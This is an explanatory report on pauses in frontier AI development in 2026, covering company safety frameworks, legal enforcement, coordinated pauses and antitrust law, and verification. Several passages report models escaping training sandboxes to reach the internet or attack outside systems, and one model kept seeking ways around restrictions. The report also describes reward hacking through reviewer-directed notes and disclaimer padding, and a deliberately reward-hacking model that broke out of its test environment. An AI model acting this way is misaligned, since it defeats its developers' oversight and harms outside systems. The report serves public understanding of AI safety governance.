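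The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework focuses on release. If a model reaches a "critical capability level", an internal governance body must accept a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google releases the model widely. For some dangers, such as a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. The first version, from May 2024, had mentioned putting development on hold. Google says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

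Anthropic's remaining promise to pause is in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix first appeared in version 3.0 and is still in version 3.4, the July text. Under it, Anthropic would delay development if it thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant and believed it had a significant lead over its rivals. If a rival were close behind, the policy would not require Anthropic to stop.

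All three companies can therefore do less if their competitors are careless. They have a sensible reason for this, since a pause by one developer protects nobody from an equally dangerous model built by another. But each company judges its rivals' conduct itself, and in a close race it can usually find one to cite as careless.

### How Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was much stricter. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of labs that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

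The pledge weakened in stages. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 after dropping an early promise to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF on its website, which few readers would have opened.

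Version 3.0 removed the pledge itself on February 24, 2026. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also gave the scientific reason that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

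In place of the trigger, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are specific enough to check, but missing one would not stop a training run. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting past Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outside hackers the company pays to try. Anthropic finished it in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

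thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why others should bind themselves if Anthropic wouldn't.

Anthropic's argument about competition is partly reasonable, since a careful company that stops may leave the field to careless ones. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when its pledge was easy to keep because its models were nowhere near the dangerous levels. Anthropic withdrew the pledge as they got closer, and the public gains little from a promise that lasts only while it is easy to keep.

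The change may also have weakened other companies' promises, since rivals can copy a weakened promise as easily as a good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its good practices because job candidates and customers ask for them.

Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely, but this promise includes no threshold or test. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saw no explanation of how Amodei would learn he was wrong.

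### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main stops that the two companies disclosed or the press reported in 2026.

| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | How long | Condition for restart | Outside check before restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all access to Claude Fable 5 (June) | Export controls, after a report on a way past its safeguards | US government; Anthropic extended the stop to all users | Until July 1 | A new safeguard | CAISI tested it |
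| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model (by July) | Failures that pre-release tests had missed | OpenAI | Not announced | New tests and monitoring | None announced |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning (summer) | Hugging Face breach; signs that Astra might be Critical | OpenAI | Two weeks; largest run until August 28 | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment standards | None announced |
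| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning (summer) | Its models' attacks on outside systems | Anthropic | Several weeks for training; some still paused on August 31 | Real-time monitoring, better isolation and manual reviews | None announced; METR review planned |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models (September) | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days, until October 1 | Repairs, better shutdown systems, no internet access | None announced |
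| OpenAI: planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | OpenAI | No end date announced | Not announced | None announced |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | A higher safety standard, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | None announced |

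The US government caused the suspension of Fable 5 through its power over exports, and Anthropic's framework played no part. This is also the only case in the table where an outsider is known to have tested the fix before the model became available again.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Few details are public, so it is hard to tell whether the company's framework required the decision or managers simply disliked the test results.

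Anthropic also made some quieter stops. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of them. Training could continue during the freeze.

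These repairs probably mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let it cheat. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, while Anthropic's public models behaved much better. The experiment supports pausing to fix a training environment even when nothing has gone wrong in public yet.

### OpenAI's second training pause and restart

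On September 20 an OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to stop the most serious kinds of activity if they could not rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

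On August 28, OpenAI decided that its training environments were secure enough to restart its largest reinforcement learning run after the first pause, but a model got out of one of its environments 23 days later.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then decided to train its frontier models with no internet access. This is a better restart condition than a general claim of stronger security, because an inspector could check it.

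That pause ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed training and internal use, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't publish the statement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, until October 23, so the public had no official word for three weeks that the pause was over. On September 28, three days before training resumed, Florida had asked a court to halt OpenAI's model development, and OpenAI had pointed to its voluntary pause in response.

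No outsider is known to have confirmed OpenAI's repairs before the restart. METR and Redwood had separately found flaws in its monitoring during their summer review. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

### Whether incidents, pressure or promises caused the pauses

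Most of the recorded pauses were responses to incidents. OpenAI said in July that its long-running model often kept looking for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up. The company withdrew staff access to the model after seeing this behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped parts of their training after their models had attacked or contacted outside systems.

The best evidence that a written promise mattered comes from OpenAI's Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Its framework required stronger safeguards during the development of such models. Altman connected the pause to this earlier commitment, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities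 outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the Hugging Face breach had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have stopped some training because of that alone.

Anthropic, however, paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer of 2026. It disclosed the pause two weeks after saying, in mid-August, that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and Nolan (2026) linked the pause to the recent incidents. Managers evidently stop training when they see a specific problem, whether or not a policy requires it.

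The November delay is harder to explain. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. But on November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a written commitment may have played some role. Anthropic was also under a lot of public pressure. METR had just estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and campaigners were condemning it for that.

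Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The price may have risen for other reasons, and investors may already have known about the delay, because Anthropic's listing documents had mentioned a delay of more than a month. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that any pause will lower a company's share price.

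None of these pauses stopped a company's work altogether. In August OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations (Fortune, 2026). By the end of that month Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning. Its November delay applies only to the next model, and only to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model.

Even a partial pause can take significant time and staff. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, but it has not published a test for deciding whether six weeks is enough.

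### The committee that can stop an OpenAI release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the board created in 2024, has an unusually clear power to overrule managers. When OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the plan in return for written commitments, several of which concern this committee.

Under those commitments, the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. It oversees safety in the development and release of models, and can require safeguards, including halting a release. It can do this even if the model is below every threshold in OpenAI's own framework, so managers can't avoid these requirements by rewriting the framework. The committee's chair can attend meetings of the company's board but may not sit on it, though other members can sit on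 the boards of both the foundation and the company. When the company's directors decide safety questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

The commitments explicitly mention halting a release, but not a training run. The committee could perhaps order a training pause as a safeguard, but managers could dispute this. The gap matters because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

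It is also unclear how much the committee has done. *Path to Astra* explains two training pauses and the decision to release a Critical model, but it doesn't mention the committee. Managers may act more carefully because they know the committee could overrule them, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

If OpenAI abolished the committee or ignored its orders, the two attorneys general could go to court over the broken commitments. They would have a much weaker case if the committee reviewed a dangerous model and allowed its release, because the commitments let the committee halt a release but don't require it to. Customers, evaluators and potential victims have no right to enforce the commitments.

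Anthropic and Google have no close equivalent. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors could eventually replace a board that ignored safety, but that is a slow way to stop a release. Google DeepMind's review bodies are part of the company whose products they review.

### How a published promise becomes law, and how a company can change it

California's SB 53 can make a developer's promise to pause legally binding. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that continues training past a threshold where its framework says it will stop can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek.

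A company can avoid much of this by choosing which promises to put in the legal document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control, and it still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

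Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would therefore probably not violate the duty to comply. The attorney general could still act if Anthropic made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risks, since SB 53 bans those wherever they appear, but an honest change of plan is not a false statement.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company whose model crosses a pause threshold on March 1 could raise the threshold on March 2, keep training, and publish the new text on March 31. The state could argue that the old text applied until the company published the new one, but no court has decided this.

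Anthropic amended its voluntary policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Such amendments are a problem because the company can move a threshold after it has seen how its models perform. Still, an amendment need not weaken a policy, and a framework that nobody could update would soon be out of date.

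Legislators could deal with this by requiring a delay of, say, 90 days before any change that weakens a pause clause takes effect, while letting stricter rules apply at once. A developer whose model had just crossed a threshold would then have to obey the old rule for three months. It would also need a reason to obey. If a new model would earn an extra $10 billion a year, as in the earlier licensing example, a six-week delay would cost its developer about $1.2 billion, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

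## Pauses agreed between competitors or between governments

A company that pauses alone can lose its lead to a rival that keeps going. If all the leading developers paused together, each would give up much less. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that a joint pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry and the one most likely to break competition law.

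### Why rivals keep going

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause training for a month. The table shows what the month is worth to one of them, after subtracting its own expected losses from accidents. The figures are invented and are the same for its rival.

| The company's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | $500M | $0 |
| Continue | $800M | $200M |
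| Continue and pay a $400M penalty | $400M | –$200M |

Without a penalty, the company earns more by continuing, whether or not its rival pauses. The same is true for the rival, so both continue and earn $200 million each instead of the $500 million each would earn if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies in July.

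The result depends on continuing alone being worth $800 million. If it were worth only $400 million, perhaps because customers avoided a company that ignored a shared danger, each developer would pause as long as it trusted the other to pause too. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because no lab could trust the others to follow.

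A penalty changes the result if it exceeds the $300 million a company gains by continuing while its rival pauses. With a $400 million penalty, pausing is the better choice in both columns. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $10 million a day for defying a suspension order. That comes to about $300 million a month, which in this example would only just cancel the gain.

A company can also promise to pause only if its rival makes the same promise. If the rival refuses, neither has to pause, and the company earns the $200 million it would have earned anyway. If the rival signs, both earn $500 million. Signing therefore can't leave the company worse off, provided that something enforces the promise once both have signed. Without enforcement, each company faces the payoffs in the first two rows of the table and has a reason to cheat.

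With more companies, the agreement has to specify how many must sign before it takes effect. If all six leading developers must sign, any one of them can block the pause. If five are enough, the sixth can stay out and profit by continuing development while its rivals pause.

Penalties deter less when some cheating goes undetected. If inspectors catch only half of the cheating, a $400 million penalty costs a cheat $200 million on average, so cheating becomes profitable again. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million or the chance of detection would have to exceed 75%.

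If one company cheats, its rivals can also punish it by restarting their own training. In a six-month pause, a company that cheats from the first day gains $300 million a month until the others notice. Everyone then trains for the rest of the six months, and the company loses $300 million a month compared with a pause that had held. Cheating is therefore profitable only if it stays hidden for more than three months, so fast detection can partly replace a penalty.

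### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The most developed scheme comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarizes its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
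3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers analyze the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only after it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme would stop work on one class of models and leave the rest of a company's training alone, so it would be easier to accept than a general halt. But the parties would need to agree on which models count as "similar". Whenever the leader's model failed a test, a company in second place would want a broad definition, because a broader pause would hold the leader back more.

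Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what obliges a developer to stop.

| Version | Binding duty | How a breach comes to light | Who can act | Speed of the remedy | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | None | Press reports, employees | The public, by criticizing the company | Fast but weak | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | A third-party evaluator and notices between the parties | The other developers, if the contract is lawful | Months or years in court | High |
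| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | The auditor's tests of every frontier model | The auditor | The same, unless the contract provides for arbitration | Medium |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | Whatever inspections and reports the law requires | A regulator | Days, if it can issue emergency orders | None |

A voluntary pause barely changes developers' incentives, because public criticism is the only penalty for breaking it. A pausing agreement could include a financial penalty, but American courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so a developer that broke the agreement might not have to pay.

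The mutual auditor is a compromise in which developers sign nothing with one another and the auditor tells them all when to stop. The auditor would see every company's results, so it could detect more than a rival could, though not a model that a developer had hidden from it. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor might help persuade a court to weigh the arrangement's benefits, but it remains risky because one company's failed test still reduces another's output.

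A legal requirement does best on all four questions about enforcement, but it needs a legislature.

### How competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in this group, and a pact to delay new models closely resembles one.

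Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides independently to stop doesn't violate it, even if its rivals then stop too. But the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement.

Safety may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A developer could reply that frontier AI also threatens people who aren't its customers, which a court might take more seriously. It could also cite a 1984 case in which the Court applied the rule of reason to college football because teams can't offer games without agreeing on some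 rules. This comparison is weaker, because AI companies can sell models without agreeing to pause.

European law has a similar ban. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty voids agreements that limit production or "technical development", and each company involved can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or $4.7 billion for a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion. An agreement is exempt if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Developers might argue that safer models meet the first two conditions, but they would have to prove all four.

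*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) points to a precedent among European carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas a pause is supposed to protect it. Still, the case shows that an agreement can be illegal even if it concerns only how fast a technology improves, not prices.

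On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They claim the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The alleged agreement was made on September 12, when Amodei published an essay on the subject and leaders of the other three publicly supported it, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs say they don't mind if a company slows down by its own choice. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

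The plaintiffs will need more evidence than public praise for an essay, since courts don't infer a conspiracy just from competitors acting alike. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and a strong one could be expensive because successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If a six-month pause made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 20 million people (invented figures), the companies would owe $720 million if they lost. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of the federal government's position on the pause.

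### What could make a joint pause lawful

Common standards carry the least antitrust risk. A standards body could define the tests and safeguards a dangerous model needs and leave each company to decide when to release. US courts must judge the work of such bodies under the rule of reason, but this protects only the body, not the companies that take part. A standard that set a shared release date or limited the size of everyone's training runs would probably look like an agreement to limit output.

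Guidance from the antitrust authorities could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this announcement a useful model for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but warns that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. Such a letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

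US antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about a broader exemption. Companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a wide antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance, and the two agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaborations between competitors.

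Most outside experts seem to agree with the agencies about an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects answers from antitrust specialists, nearly all of whom oppose a special exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One says industries have often used safety as cover for standards that reduced competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the specialists and doesn't name them beside their answers, so this is only rough evidence of what the profession thinks.

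AI companies disagree about whether they need a government waiver to work together on safety. Anthropic proposed a limited one, but Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies could cooperate without it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Both may be right, because the companies could probably share tests without a waiver but would probably need one to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

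A government order to pause would remove the antitrust problem, since companies that stop because the law requires it haven't conspired. American courts also generally protect rivals who lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition.

### The proposals of 2026

In July, employees of several leading labs, some of them senior, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is the problem in the payoff table. They claimed that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They didn't ask anyone to stop, and Fortune describes the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague. OpenAI's Leo Gao, one of the signatories, went further and compared rapid self-improvement in AI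 to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, set out the idea in three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. It says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The evaluators matter for the later steps because they could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

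By late November he was relying more on legislation. His second essay proposed a legal waiting period before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* puts the wait at 60 to 90 days and says the government could also block models that failed independent tests. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of AI development for about half its time as the newest model, and a 14-day wait for about 8%. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

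In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September, and that it would test advanced models before release. FINRA's power to fine and expel brokers works because federal law requires nearly all of them to belong. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told employees that the AI body would have to start without the government in the lead, in which case a company that disliked a test result could leave.

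### Washington, Beijing and a possible agreement

The Trump administration opposes a general slowdown. Trump has dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*) and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, though it is studying how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

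The administration's actions have been less consistent. Besides taking Fable 5 off the market, officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune reports. The administration is evidently willing to hold back a particular model that worries it, but not the whole industry.

China's state media also attacked Amodei's plan. The *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, and *China Daily* objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". This criticism has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China would have to accept limits on its training while the United States tried to keep it behind.

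After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and what it calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the hotline. Neither arrangement limits what anyone may train. A hotline could still lead to further agreements, though perhaps slowly. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons nine years later.

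States that agreed to a pause would face the same payoffs as companies, but no court could fine a government that cheated. The other side would have to impose the penalty itself, by restarting its own training or cutting off trade. That makes verification even more important.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

A large training run is hard to hide completely because it needs so many chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois Act, would take 30,000 chips a little over three months if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. With cooling, those chips would draw about 42 megawatts. With only 3,000 chips, a secret run would draw about 4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data center, but it would take more than two and a half years. These are round figures for chips introduced in 2022, and newer chips and better training methods make hiding easier.

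| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | A stock of chips large enough for a frontier run | Smuggled chips, and what the declared ones are doing |
| Data-center power | Large undeclared sites, and sudden changes at known ones | Small sites, and training at a site that normally serves customers |
| Computing records | Long runs across many chips, if the records are genuine | Falsified records, and training disguised as other work |
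| Inspectors | Code, checkpoints and plans at the sites they visit | Sites nobody has told them about |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and deliberate deception | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or very few |

Inspectors could inventory chips most reliably by counting them as they leave the factory. Felstead notes that one company, TSMC, has a near monopoly on making advanced semiconductors, so inspectors could do this at a few factories. The many chips already in use would be harder to trace.

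Reinforcement learning is hard to detect from power data and computing records. During that stage of training, the model spends much of its time producing answers to practice tasks, which to an outsider looks similar to serving customers. Inspectors could ask a company to rerun a random sample of its recorded work and check that the results match the records, but they would need access to code and weights that the company wants to protect.

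In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that six largely independent methods could eventually verify whether states were following agreed rules on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. But many of the devices had not yet been built or thoroughly tested, so a pause agreed in 2026 would have to rely mostly on people and on fairly crude measurements.

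Several imperfect methods can work well together. If four independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76%, just enough for the $400 million penalty in the payoff table to deter cheating. In practice the methods would not be independent, because a secret site might escape the chip count, the power survey and the inspectors, leaving a whistleblower as the only protection. Whistleblowers could become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, since fewer people would know what was going on.

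Inspections can also cause legal trouble if they reveal rivals' plans to each other. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a company had kept to the agreement would reduce both this risk and the fear of losing secrets. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a credible pause must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Even perfect monitoring would be of little use if the parties disagreed about which activities had to stop.

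### The main objections to a pause

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. That risk depends on how far ahead American developers are. If Chinese developers were, hypothetically, nine months behind, a six-month American pause would reduce the lead to three months, and a one-year pause would put China ahead. The lead could shrink faster if Chinese companies copied American models or stole their weights during the pause.

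Thezvi replies that the lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He also points out that the objection applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everyone. This seems the right question, because someone who says no must have a different objection, such as the benefits lost during a pause.

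During a training pause, companies might keep buying chips and improving their methods, then use all of these gains at once when it ends. If the computing power available for a single run quadruples each year, the first run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the last one before it. This would only bring the company back to where it would have been without the pause, but it would skip the models in between, in which researchers might have noticed warning signs. An agreement could limit the jump by capping the size of the first new runs, or by also covering research and chip purchases, though research would be much harder to monitor than chips.

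Critics also distrust the people proposing to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. A leading company benefits if a pause keeps its competitors behind it, and Ferguson is suspicious of exemptions for similar reasons. This objection is strong against a private agreement whose members set their own limits, but weaker against a law that applies to every frontier developer, including Anthropic, and leaves the decisions to an independent regulator.

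Waiting does harm even if everyone's motives are good. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and some patients would die during a delay. If, to use invented figures again, a six-month pause cost the world $500 billion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point to be worthwhile. Nobody can reliably measure such a small change in the risk.

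The value of a pause depends partly on what researchers would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to show the behavior that worries him now. He compares studying that behavior in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive people and break into computer systems, so researchers can study the causes directly, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.
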